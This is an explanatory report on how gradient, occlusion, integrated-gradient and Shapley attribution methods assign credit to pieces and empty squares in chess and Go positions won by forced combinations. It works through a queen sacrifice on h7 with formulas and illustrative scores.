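# Saliency and Shapley attributions for chess and Go positions decided by forced tactical sequences

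## Forced sequences, evaluations and what an attribution explains

Attribution methods explain a computer model's output by dividing it among the parts of the input. Researchers developed them largely on image classifiers, where the parts are pixels, and have since applied them to programs that play board games. In chess, the output is usually a score for a position, and the parts are the pieces or the squares they stand on. In Go, the parts are the stones. An attribution map gives each square, piece or stone a number for its contribution to the output, and most authors draw the map as a coloured board.

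An attribution map is easy to read when the score rests on something plainly visible, such as an extra rook. But many positions owe their score to a combination several moves deep, and the squares where it ends may be empty when the program scores the position. No published study appears to compare the main attribution methods on a neural network's score in such positions. There is only partial evidence on whether a map credits the squares of the coming moves or only the pieces now on the board. It comes from puzzle studies, single positions that authors analysed with an engine, some work on Go, and experiments on the internals of chess networks.

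### A queen sacrifice on h7

A short example comes from Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*. Chess players name a square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side. It is White's turn, and the white queen captures on h7, next to the black king. This gives check, and the king has to take the queen. A white rook then moves to h5 and gives checkmate along the h-column. The rook covers h6 and also h8, behind the king, but it does not cover g6, which lies diagonally from h5. A white bishop guards that square, and without the bishop the king would simply step out. (For the mate to hold, g7 and g8 must be closed to the king as well, either because black men stand there or because White controls them.)

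| Piece or square | In the current position | In the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| White queen | Can reach h7 | Captures on h7 and is lost there |
| Black piece or pawn on h7 | Stands on h7 | Falls to the queen |
| Black king | Stands next to h7 | Recaptures on h7 and has no way out |
| White rook | Stands somewhere other than h5 | Lands on h5 with mate |
| White bishop | Stands away from the king | Guards g6 |
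| h5 | Empty | The rook's landing square |
| g6 | No threat to White's plan yet | The king's way out, once the king is on h7 |

A player who stopped calculating after the king's recapture would find White a queen down. The position is winning only because of the rook move that follows, to a square that is currently empty.

A line of play like this is a forced sequence, meaning that each reply is the only legal move or the only tolerable one, so the outcome is settled in advance. In most practical cases, the player has other legal moves but none that are tolerable. For example, a player may be free to decline a recapture but will then be a rook behind with nothing in return. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, needed a rule that a computer could apply to many thousands of puzzles. Their puzzle collection already guaranteed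 a single winning move at each of the solver's turns. For the opponent's reply, they used a small, weak network and discarded every puzzle in which it gave the expected reply a probability below 50%. This tests how obvious the reply looks, which is similar to, but not the same as, whether it is forced.

The best line of play for both sides from a position is its principal variation. Jenner and colleagues count each turn by either player as one move, which chess players would call a half-move or ply, and this report does the same. The queen's capture is the 1st move, the king's recapture the 2nd and the rook's mate the 3rd. Chess books count only the winner's turns, which is why the caption in *Explain Your Move* reads "Mate in 2". A future-move square is one on which a later move of the principal variation lands. In the running position, h5 is the clearest example. The square h7 is also a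 future-move square, but a black piece already occupies it, so credit there could reflect either that piece or the coming exchange, and a reader can't tell which from the map alone.

In Go, players place stones on the intersections of a grid and capture an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. A player can secure a capture several turns in advance if each threat leaves the defender only one useful reply. In one position that Puri and colleagues discuss, Black places a stone beneath a group of four white stones and needs the next few turns to surround it, so the points where the later black stones will go are still empty when the fight begins.

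### Scores from a search and scores from a single pass

Chess programs produce a score in two quite different ways, and an attribution inherits the difference.

Stockfish is a widely used open-source chess engine. Stockfish 10, the version in Puri and colleagues' chess experiments, evaluates positions with a heuristic and searches ahead using alpha-beta pruning, which plays out moves and replies and drops lines that cannot change the result. In the running example, a search three moves deep reaches a board with the rook on h5 and the black king in checkmate. The search doesn't need the heuristic to evaluate that board, because the rules of chess determine the result.

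How the engine reports that result matters for attribution. Engines normally score in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, and Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, points out that they often represent a forced mate by an arbitrarily large constant. If removing the bishop destroys the mate, the drop in the raw score then reflects whatever constant the programmers chose. Spinnato's remedy is to convert the centipawn score *s* into a winning probability for White,

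p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 · s)).

An even position gives 0.5, a one-pawn advantage about 0.59, a ten-pawn advantage about 0.98, and a mate score practically 1. Very different winning positions therefore become hard to distinguish, and a map on this scale assigns almost no importance to a piece whose removal turns a forced mate into a ten-pawn lead.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an engine built around a neural network. The network takes in a position and has two outputs, which share most of their computation. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head gives the probabilities that the player to move will win, draw or lose. The full engine adds a tree search, so a published "Leela evaluation" may also be a searched score. But one can run the network alone, in a single pass. That pass never processes a board with a rook on h5, so any information about the mate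 in the outputs must come from the current arrangement of pieces.

Single-pass play can be strong. According to Jenner and colleagues, an account on the chess site Lichess that used only a Leela policy network reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. It is harder to say how the network does this. It may have learned that certain arrangements around a king tend to win, or it may do something like looking ahead inside its own layers. A map of the value head would show different things in each case.

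The effect of removing a piece has a different meaning depending on whether the score comes from a search or from a value head. If a researcher takes the bishop off the board and queries Stockfish, the engine searches the new position and finds that the king escapes through g6. The change in score then more or less reflects the chess position, whereas a change in the value head's output reflects the network's evaluation, which may be mistaken. A network that missed the mate could give White a poor score, and a perfectly accurate map would show which pieces contributed to that score. A weakness of searched scores is that they depend on search time. Spinnato gave Stockfish 17.1 five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each altered one. A tenth of a second is ample for a mate on the third move, but with a much longer combination, the shorter search could account for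 some of the apparent effect of removing a piece.

A map can explain the choice of a move as well as the score, and chess researchers have done both. In another of Puri and colleagues' positions, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and a rook. White's queen, on d1, plays no part in the trap. Removing it changes the value of the position substantially but leaves the bishop move about as good relative to the alternatives, so the queen matters to the score but not to the choice. Puri and colleagues built their method to explain such choices, whereas Spinnato decomposes the score, and he makes the same distinction between the two projects.

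### From the input to a map

The network's input is a stack of grids. Leela has one 8-by-8 grid for each type of piece on each side, twelve in all, with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. A few more grids encode castling rights and similar information. The piece grids contain 768 numbers, at most 32 of which can be ones. In the running position, the grid for White's rooks has a 1 on the rook's present square. Because h5 is empty, all twelve grids have a 0 there, and nothing in the input represents the rook's move to that square.

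Some Leela networks also take earlier positions as input. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, used models that read 21 grids for each of eight positions, the current one and the seven before it. They note that such a model could score the same position differently depending on how the players reached it. An attribution over the full input can therefore assign some of the credit to earlier positions. Jenner and colleagues retrained their copy of Leela to work from the current board alone.

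Three kinds of method turn such an input, or the position behind it, into a map. Gradient attribution measures how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in each input number. Occlusion removes one piece at a time, queries the program again and records how the output changes. Shapley attribution averages the difference a piece makes over all possible orders of adding the pieces to the board. Many authors call the maps from gradient and occlusion methods saliency maps.

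Not every method works with both kinds of score. Puri and colleagues observe that gradients require access to the internals of a differentiable model, and that Stockfish is not differentiable. Gradient maps can therefore be computed only for networks, while occlusion and Shapley values need only a program that returns a score. As a result, much of the published evidence on chess comes from applying occlusion or Shapley values to a searching engine, whose score is quite different from the output of a value head in a single pass.

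Software for the value head does exist. *Chess Value Saliency*, a worked example in the documentation of the tdhook software library, computes gradient maps for a small Leela-format network in a position that the network scores at 0.54 for a win, 0.12 for a draw and 0.34 for a loss. It produces a separate map for each number and displays one input grid out of the stack. According to the accompanying text, the maps show which squares are "most important for the model's predictions".

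### Which pieces, or which place?

That phrase can refer to the pieces now on the board that the score depends on, or to the squares where the decisive play happens. These often coincide in a quiet position, but they differ in the running position. There, the winning score depends on a queen, a rook and a bishop on their current squares, while the decisive play happens on h7 and h5, and the king cannot use g6.

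An attribution map is good at showing which pieces matter in a forced sequence but poor at showing where the sequence will play out, because it distributes the network's output over its input, which consists of pieces on their present squares. Without the rook there is no mate, and without the bishop the king escapes, so a method that tests such removals has a fair chance of finding both pieces. Similarly, *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* tested several saliency methods on a network trained to evaluate positions in Breakthrough, a simpler board game, and reports that the more applicable ones gave insight into the importance of the different pieces.

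Hammersborg and Strümke object that removing or adding a single piece is likely to change the whole nature of a chess position, which makes it hard to isolate the piece's contribution. They also tried GradCAM, a common gradient-based method, on Leela models. The maps highlighted relevant pieces and squares but left others blank, and they thought it safe to assume that those also affected the model's output. A position without a king is illegal, so neither Puri and colleagues nor Spinnato can score a king by removing it. In the running position, this excludes the black king, which makes the second move and is the target of the third.

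Crediting the square is a more basic problem, because a method that removes pieces has nothing to remove on h5. Such a method can credit the rook's mate only to the square where the rook stands now. Puri and colleagues list as a limitation that their maps cannot show when it matters that a square is empty, although empty squares and files are often important in chess and Go. A gradient map does assign a number to h5, because the zeros there are also inputs, but that number describes a slight change to the present input and need not have anything to do with a rook arriving two moves later. Spinnato states that his piece scores do not indicate what a player should do.

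One way around this is to look beyond the current board. *PVCFA*, a GitHub project by the user mrcMlnr that has not been peer reviewed, perturbs pieces along a chosen line of moves and is meant to show their part in the whole action rather than only in the next move. In the running position, such a procedure would reach a board where the rook stands on h5. But it needs the line of play as an input, so the engine that supplied the line has already located the decisive moves, and the attribution only adds which pieces mattered along the way.

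## Which squares gradient and occlusion maps can credit

Unless it is given a line of play, an attribution method uses only the current board. For most of the common methods, the formula alone then determines how much credit an empty square such as h5 can receive, however well the network evaluates the position.

### Four formulas

Let F(x) be the output to explain, here the win probability from the value head, and let x_i be one of the network's inputs, such as the entry for "white rook on h5". *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the formulas for several gradient methods and for occlusion side by side.

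The plain gradient is

∂F/∂x_i,

the rate at which the output changes as x_i moves away from its present value. For "white rook on h5" that value is 0, so the gradient estimates the effect of raising it slightly, to 0.01 for instance, as if a hundredth of a rook had appeared on the square. No chess position looks like that, but the network is an ordinary mathematical function and has a slope there all the same. The plain gradient on h5 can therefore be non-zero.

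This slope measures the effect of adding a rook, whereas the combination moves one that White already has, so the slope does not credit the coming rook move. By the time of the mate, six piece inputs have changed. The inputs for the queen, the rook, the black king and the black piece on h7 have gone from 1 to 0 on their present squares, and the inputs for a black king on h7 and a white rook on h5 have gone from 0 to 1. The slope for h5 covers only one of these six changes, and only for a very small increase from 0.

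The code in the tdhook tutorial computes such a map for a win probability by taking the gradient of that output with respect to every number in the input. It then draws the gradients for only one input grid, the one with index 1. If the network orders its grids as Hammersborg and Strümke list them for their own model, that grid holds the knights of the side to move. Black is to move in the tutorial's position and has one knight, so 63 of the 64 coloured squares would then show gradients for knights that aren't there.

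The second formula multiplies the gradient by the input:

x_i · ∂F/∂x_i.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes gradient × input as roughly treating the network as a linear model, in which each input contributes its value times its slope. If h5 is empty, the inputs for a white rook and every other piece on that square are 0, so they contribute 0.

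Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, compare the position with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the map is to explain:

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The integral averages the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the actual position. If the baseline is an empty board, all the pieces fade in together, each at half strength halfway along the path. The entries for h5 are 0 at both ends, so the first factor, the difference between them, is 0 and h5 gets no credit.

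Occlusion of a single piece is

F(x) − F(x with x_i set to 0).

Occluding h5 leaves the board unchanged. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion, like integrated gradients, equals x_i times an average slope. For occlusion, the average is taken as x_i alone varies between 0 and its present value. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion thus all multiply a difference in the input by a slope. On h5 that difference is zero, so all three methods give the square zero credit, however steep the slope.

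Ancona and colleagues illustrate the contrast with the plain gradient using two investments, whose final value is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradient is larger for the second, so the next dollar should go there. But if an investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produced 105,000 of the final 115,000. When no white rook stands on h5, the input for one is like an investment nobody has made yet. Its gradient may be large, but it contributes nothing to the current output.

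### Where the value of the combination goes

Integrated gradients have a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the score of the position and the score of the baseline:

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′).

Suppose a network gives White a win probability of 0.95 in the running position and 0.05 on the baseline. The method then has to distribute the difference of 0.90, but it cannot assign any of it to a piece entry on h5. If the network has detected the mate, the method must credit any resulting increase in the score to pieces now on the board or to inputs that do not represent pieces.

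According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), only twelve of Leela's 112 input grids show the current pieces. Most of the others hold earlier positions, which can also receive some of the credit, and the four for castling rights are filled with ones where the right exists. Hammersborg and Strümke's own network has a grid of all ones. Such grids have a 1 on every square, including h5, so integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline can assign credit there. A map that sums all the grids may therefore show some colour on h5, and the values in a map of only the piece grids may not add up to the score. Using the same constant grids in the baseline avoids the problem, because the difference between input and baseline is then zero on those grids.

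Completeness determines only the sum of the credits, not how they are divided among the pieces. Suppose a toy score is F = q·r·b, where q, r and b are the inputs for the white queen, rook and bishop on their present squares. The score is 1 if all three are there and 0 if any is missing. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from an empty board, raising all three inputs together from 0 to 1. When each input equals α, the slope for each piece is α², which averages 1/3 over the path, so each piece gets a credit of 1/3. Occlusion gives each piece a credit of 1 because removing any one of them reduces the score to 0. Gradient times input also gives each piece a credit of 1. Each of these two methods' credits therefore add up to 3, although the score is only 1.

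Neither answer is simply wrong. Occlusion is exact for the removal of one piece, and integrated gradients are exact for the removal of all three. For two pieces both fail. Taking away the queen and the rook costs 1, but their credits add up to 2 under occlusion and to 2/3 under integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare is exact for groups of every size unless the network behaves linearly, since one number per input leaves no room for interactions. In their tests on images and text, the agreement between summed occlusion credits and the actual change in output fell steadily as they removed more inputs at once. A combination is an interaction by nature, so this weakness affects precisely the positions at issue here. (Shapley values obey the same sum rule as integrated gradients, under the name efficiency.)

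### The running position, square by square

The table shows the values each method can assign through the current piece grids in the running position. "Any value" means the formula sets no limit, so the result depends on the network.

| Piece or square | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from an empty board | Removal of one piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | Any value | Any value | Any value | Loss of the mate and of a queen |
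| White rook | Any value | Any value | Any value | Loss of the mate and of a rook |
| White bishop | Any value | Any value | Any value | Loss of the mate and of a bishop |
| Black king | Any value | Any value | Any value | No result, since the position would be illegal |
| Black piece or pawn on h7 | Any value | Any value | Any value | No loss for White in a correctly searched score |
| h5, empty | Any value | 0 | 0 | Nothing to remove |
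| g6, empty | Any value | 0 | 0 | Nothing to remove |

A map of the pieces that support White's score should leave h7 blank, even though the sacrifice takes place there. If a researcher removes the black piece on h7 and the position is still legal, with the black king not already in check on White's turn, White can still move the queen to that square. This produces the same board as the original capture, and the rest of the combination runs as before. A correct search would therefore score the altered position at least as highly for White. A value head's output may still change, because it need not agree with a search.

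Gradient times input and integrated gradients can credit h7 only through the entry for the black piece there. The entry for a white queen on h7 is 0, as is the entry for a white rook on h5, so neither method can credit the queen's arrival. The plain gradient can be nonzero even where an entry is 0, so a board drawn from it may colour an occupied square because of a piece that isn't on it.

Mücke and Pfahler's experiment in *Check Mate* (2022) allows a rough test of this pattern. They trained a network to classify positions as no check, check or checkmate, applied several attribution methods to it and compared the maps with masks derived from the rules of chess. The "no check" mask marks all squares that the opponent controls, many of them empty. The "checkmate" mask marks only the pieces whose removal would undo the mate. The table gives the average correlation distance between maps and masks,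 where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no correlation.

| Method | "No check" mask, with empty squares | "Checkmate" mask, pieces only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (saliency map) | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 1.05 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Occlusion | 1.02 | 0.05 |

Of these four methods, the plain gradient comes closest where the mask includes empty squares and is furthest off where the mask contains only pieces. The arithmetic would lead us to expect this order, but the results are weak confirmation. Even the plain gradient barely correlates with the mask that includes empty squares, and its results vary considerably between positions. Mücke and Pfahler take the poor match as a sign that the network uses other criteria to recognise the absence of check. Occlusion's near-perfect score on the pieces-only mask owes much to how they built that mask,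 because they found the essential pieces by removing them one at a time, which is what occlusion does. The task also requires no lookahead, since a checkmate is already on the board.

### Other baselines and other encodings

The zeros on h5 depend on what the method compares the position with and on how the programmer encodes the board as numbers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that a study should report them along with the map.

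The average input is one of the usual baselines. If a white rook stands on h5 in 1% of the training positions, the white-rook entry for h5 is 0.01 in the average position and 0 in the position being explained, so integrated gradients can assign the square some credit. The amount is likely to be small, and it would reflect only the difference between having no rook on h5 and the average of 0.01. A baseline with only the two kings is more natural in chess. It is a legal position and a certain draw, so a competent network should give it a win probability near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for a baseline. But the kings then have the same entries in the position and in the baseline, so the black king receives exactly zero credit even though it is the target of the combination.

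Changing the path between baseline and position helps little. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that completeness also holds for paths other than the straight line. However, h5 still gets no credit if its entry stays at 0 along the whole path. Only a path on which a rook faded in on h5 and out again could leave credit there, and someone would have to choose to route it through h5.

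Gradient times input also depends on how the board is encoded. If a programmer reverses the piece grids, so that 0 marks a piece and 1 marks its absence, and adjusts the network's first layer to keep every score the same, the network plays exactly as before. But gradient times input now gives zero to the entry of each piece on the board and could credit the absence of a rook on h5. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports this kind of sensitivity to input transformations for gradient times input and for methods with an all-zero reference point. Integrated gradients from an empty board would not change if the programmer reversed the baseline as well. The blank on h5 therefore results from the choice of encoding under gradient times input, but from the comparison with an empty board under integrated gradients.

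A programmer can also add an input grid that marks empty spaces, with a 1 on every vacant square in chess or vacant point in Go. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline can then credit a point for being empty. But an all-zero input no longer represents an empty board, which would have a 1 everywhere in the new grid. If the researcher uses the real empty board as the baseline, integrated gradients again gives vacant points zero credit because they match the baseline.

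Similarly, Ancona and colleagues show an image of a handwritten zero in which integrated gradients give high attributions to the blank middle, where the lack of strokes is a good clue to the digit. By the formula, this can happen only if the blank pixels have different values from the baseline.

### Flat scores and changed positions

Even on occupied squares, a forced win can distort a gradient map. One reason is that a win probability cannot rise above 1. The gradient of a standard probability output contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the win probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a network that is nearly certain of the mate produces much smaller gradients than one that is undecided. Because the factor multiplies every number on the map, it doesn't change a picture with rescaled colours, but it makes the pieces in a decided position appear to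 matter less when positions are compared. One can avoid this by explaining the raw score from which the network computes the probability, as Sarpong and Commey do in their general definition for models with several output classes.

Flat regions inside the network cause more trouble because they can affect some inputs and not others. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is responsible for the entire output. Integrated gradients handle this case by averaging the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct total of 1.

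In chess, integrated gradients computes gradients on boards where pieces have fractional values, which the network was not trained on. *Explain Your Move* objects more generally that gradient methods rely on perturbations without physical meaning. The calculation takes little compute, since Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the path usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total.

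Removing a whole piece has the advantage of producing a real board, but that board may contain a different tactic. In the position from *Explain Your Move* with the bishop trap on b6, a black pawn on c6 plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive. A change in the score would then measure the new opportunity, not the pawn's role in the trap.

The running position has the same difficulty, though less obviously. Without the bishop, the queen sacrifice fails, but White doesn't have to play it. A searching engine will choose the best alternative, so the bishop's credit becomes the gap between the mate and that alternative. If the alternative also wins, the gap nearly vanishes on a scale of winning probabilities such as Spinnato's. The queen has the opposite problem. Removing her takes away White's strongest piece as well as the combination, so her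 credit would be large even in a position with no sacrifice.

*Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* describes a method that also moves pieces to other squares, which lets it score the king. The paper reports results on a par with existing techniques on 102 chess puzzles. The method may move a rook to h5, but the credit would still go to the rook, not to the square, because the method estimates the importance of the piece it moves.

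### The importance of an empty square

One can defend these maps as correctly showing which pieces the score depends on. *Explain Your Move* describes saliency maps as showing how a model's output depends on its input, and the input contains the rook only on its present square. On this view, zero is the correct value for h5, and a reader who wants to know where the rook is going can find it in the engine's principal variation.

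This seems right for the pieces, but the score depends on more than the pieces. If a white pawn stood on h5, the rook could not land there and the mate would disappear. The score therefore depends, or should depend, on h5 being empty, and a method that only removes pieces cannot detect even that dependence. *Explain Your Move* acknowledges this gap and suggests perturbations that add pieces to the board as future work.

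Occlusion can credit an empty square with a small change to its formula. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* defines occlusion with a freely chosen replacement value for each input. Replacing the 0 for a white pawn on h5 with a 1 adds a pawn there, which removes the mate, so occlusion gives h5 credit.

However, the result depends heavily on which piece is added. A black pawn on h5 would not save Black, because the rook could capture it and give mate on the same square. A second white rook on h5 would strengthen White and might create a quicker win. Covering the whole board would mean trying up to ten kinds of non-king piece on at least 32 empty squares, or about 300 queries or more for one position. Each addition also changes the material balance, so one would need to compare the effect on h5 with the effect of adding the same piece elsewhere.

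Hammersborg and Strümke train a second network to hide as much of the board as possible from a copy of the chess network. For an empty square, their map shows the highest probability, across all kinds of piece, that the second network leaves the corresponding input visible, so the map can colour h5. But if hiding an input means multiplying it by zero, as is usual for such masks, the chess network receives the same input whether an empty square is hidden or visible. Keeping the square visible then can't help the chess network play accurately, so a bright colour there is poor evidence that the square matters.

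Adding pieces tests more directly whether an empty square matters, but it would still not single out the square the rook will move to. A white pawn on any square between the rook and h5 stops the mate, as does a pawn on h5 itself. The map would therefore highlight the whole route, and a reader could not tell from it where the rook will stop.

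## How Shapley values divide the credit for a combination

Removing one piece at a time counts the value of a combination several times over. Shapley values avoid this by also using boards with several pieces missing. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In a chess attribution, the players are the pieces. A coalition is the set of pieces left on the board after the researcher removes the others, and its payoff is the program's score for the resulting board.

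### The formula with pieces as players

Let N be the n pieces that share the credit, and let v(S) be the score when only the coalition S of these pieces remains. The Shapley value of piece i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before piece i. The second is the piece's marginal contribution, the change in the score when it joins the coalition S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when piece i is added, taken over every order in which the pieces can be put on the board one at a time. With three pieces, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other piece and 1/3 for the coalition of both.

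The values add up exactly to the difference between the full board and the board without the n pieces:

Σ_i φ_i = v(N) − v(∅).

This is efficiency, the Shapley counterpart of completeness. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier sketch the proof in *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025). In any single order, the players' contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅) because the intermediate scores cancel, so the averages over all orders have the same total. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) lists efficiency with three other axioms, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Linearity means the values for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of their values. Nullity gives zero to a player that never changes the score, and symmetry gives equal credit to players that always have the same effect.

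An empty square such as h5 gets no credit because it is not a player, and by efficiency the players' values already add up to the full amount. If the input entry "white rook on h5" were added as a player, it would get zero, as it does under integrated gradients, because it is the same in the position and in the baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) recommends using this effect deliberately. To explain a refused loan, one can choose a baseline that matches the applicant on features such as age, so that only features the applicant can change receive credit.

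Calculating Shapley values exactly for n pieces requires scoring every coalition, which means 2^n boards. Three pieces require eight boards, but the 30 non-king pieces in the starting position require more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model. For positions with many pieces, researchers usually have to estimate the values from a sample of boards.

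### The queen sacrifice in numbers

In the running example, every piece stays in place except the white queen, rook and bishop, each of which can be present or absent. The scores below are invented win probabilities for White.

| Which of the three pieces remain | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Queen | 0.70 |
| Rook | 0.60 |
| Bishop | 0.55 |
| Queen and rook | 0.80 |
| Queen and bishop | 0.75 |
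| Rook and bishop | 0.65 |
| All three | 1.00 |

If any of the three pieces is missing, there is no combination, and the queen, rook and bishop add 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 to the score whenever they are present. With all three present, these separate values would bring the score to 0.85, but it is 1.00 because the pieces together can force mate.

The queen adds 0.20 if it comes first or second and 0.35 if it comes last and completes the trio. It comes last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3 · 0.20 + 1/3 · 0.35 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the rook 0.15 and the bishop 0.10.

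| Piece | Separate worth | Shapley value | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Rook | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Bishop | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The three pieces together raise the score by 0.50, from 0.50 to 1.00. The drops from removing each piece separately add up to 0.80, because each removal destroys the mate and the 0.15 that the mate is worth is counted three times. The Shapley values correctly add up to 0.50, but none of them equals the drop in score from removing that piece from the board. Removing the queen, for example, lowers the score by 0.35, but its Shapley value is 0.25. Spinnato gives the same warning about his piece scores for chess positions.

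The queen receives the most credit although White gives it away on the first move. It gets 0.20 of its 0.25 from boards without a combination, where it is simply a strong piece. The mate adds only 0.05, the same as for the rook and the bishop, so the three pieces would rank the same without the mate. A bright queen on a Shapley map is therefore poor evidence that the program has detected the sacrifice.

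### Two pieces that can do the same job

In many combinations, one piece is indispensable and two others are interchangeable. Suppose that a white knight also guards g6 in the running position. The rook can then mate with the help of either the bishop or the knight. For simplicity, the score is 1 if White has the mate and 0 otherwise, and the queen stays on the board throughout.

If the pieces are added one at a time, the rook completes the mate in four of the six possible orders, all those where it doesn't come first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. The bishop completes the mate only if the rook is already there and the knight is not, which happens in one order, so its value is 1/6. The knight's value is also 1/6.

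| Piece | Shapley value | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | 2/3 | 1 |
| Bishop | 1/6 | 0 |
| Knight | 1/6 | 0 |

Removal gives both guards zero because either one alone still covers g6. A reader could conclude that White needs neither, although the king escapes through g6 if both are gone. The Shapley values do show that the two pieces matter, but not how much they matter together. The guards' credits add up to only 1/3, while removing both loses the whole point.

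There is also an argument for the removal scores. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) draw on the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. Their example is a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The temperature is the better explanation because neither mutation is necessary on its own. They consider this view "fundamentally at odds" with dividing the outcome additively among the temperature and the mutations. The rook corresponds to the temperature and the two guards to the mutations, so on this view it is sensible to score the rook 1 and each guard 0. These scores suit someone asking which piece White cannot do without, but the Shapley values are more useful for finding every piece with a role in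 the mate.

### The part of the score that belongs to the trio

In the queen sacrifice, 0.15 of the score belongs to no single piece. Game theory has a measure for this part, which papers on neural networks call the Harsanyi dividend or Harsanyi interaction. For a coalition S it is

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} · v(T).

The formula takes the score of the coalition and removes everything that its smaller coalitions already explain. For the queen, rook and bishop this gives

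I = 1.00 − (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.65) + (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.55) − 0.50 = 0.15.

The interaction of each pair is zero. For the queen and the rook, for example, it is 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0. The interactions of the single pieces are their separate worths of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes the interaction of a set as the additional benefit its members produce by working together, compared with working individually or in smaller groups. That is close to what a chess player means by a combination.

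Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) apply the measure to stones in Go in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*. They treat each interaction as an AND relation, which contributes to the score only when every stone in the set is on the board. The score of any reduced board is then the sum of the interactions whose stones are all present. In the chess example, the board with the queen and rook but not the bishop scores 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80, and the 0.15 is added only when the bishop is also there.

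This form describes interchangeable pieces less naturally. In the example with two guards, the rook and bishop have an interaction of 1, as do the rook and knight. The three pieces together must then have an interaction of −1, or the same mate would count twice. Zhou and colleagues add OR interactions for such cases, which contribute when at least one stone in the set remains. With the rook fixed on the board, a single OR interaction of 1 between bishop and knight replaces the three AND terms.

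The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Zhou and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is White's win probability. Suppose a position is even, and each of two extra pieces would multiply White's odds by nine. The win probability is 0.90 with one of them and about 0.99 with both. Their interaction is zero on the log-odds scale but about −0.31 on the probability scale, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Researchers have to rule out this effect before they can read an interaction as a sign of a combination.

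### Equal shares say nothing about the moves

The Shapley value of a piece is the sum of its equal shares in all the interactions it belongs to. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) gives the formula

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} I(S ∪ {i}) / (|S| + 1).

For the queen this is 0.20 + 0.15/3 = 0.25, as before. The mate adds 0.05 to the credit of each of the three pieces, whether the piece is sacrificed, delivers the mate or only guards a square. If a score is zero until the last piece of the combination is in place, all the pieces get the same credit. Kumar and colleagues prove this for any score that depends entirely on the full coalition. Integrated gradients gave the same result for the toy score q·r·b.

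The Shapley formula averages over the orders in which a researcher could put the pieces on the board, giving each order the same weight. These orders are unrelated to the order of moves, which even the full list of coalition scores doesn't record. In another position, the rook might be sacrificed and the queen might give mate with the bishop's help. If the eight boards for that position had the same scores as in the table, every interaction and Shapley value would be the same as for the queen sacrifice, even though the queen and rook had exchanged roles.

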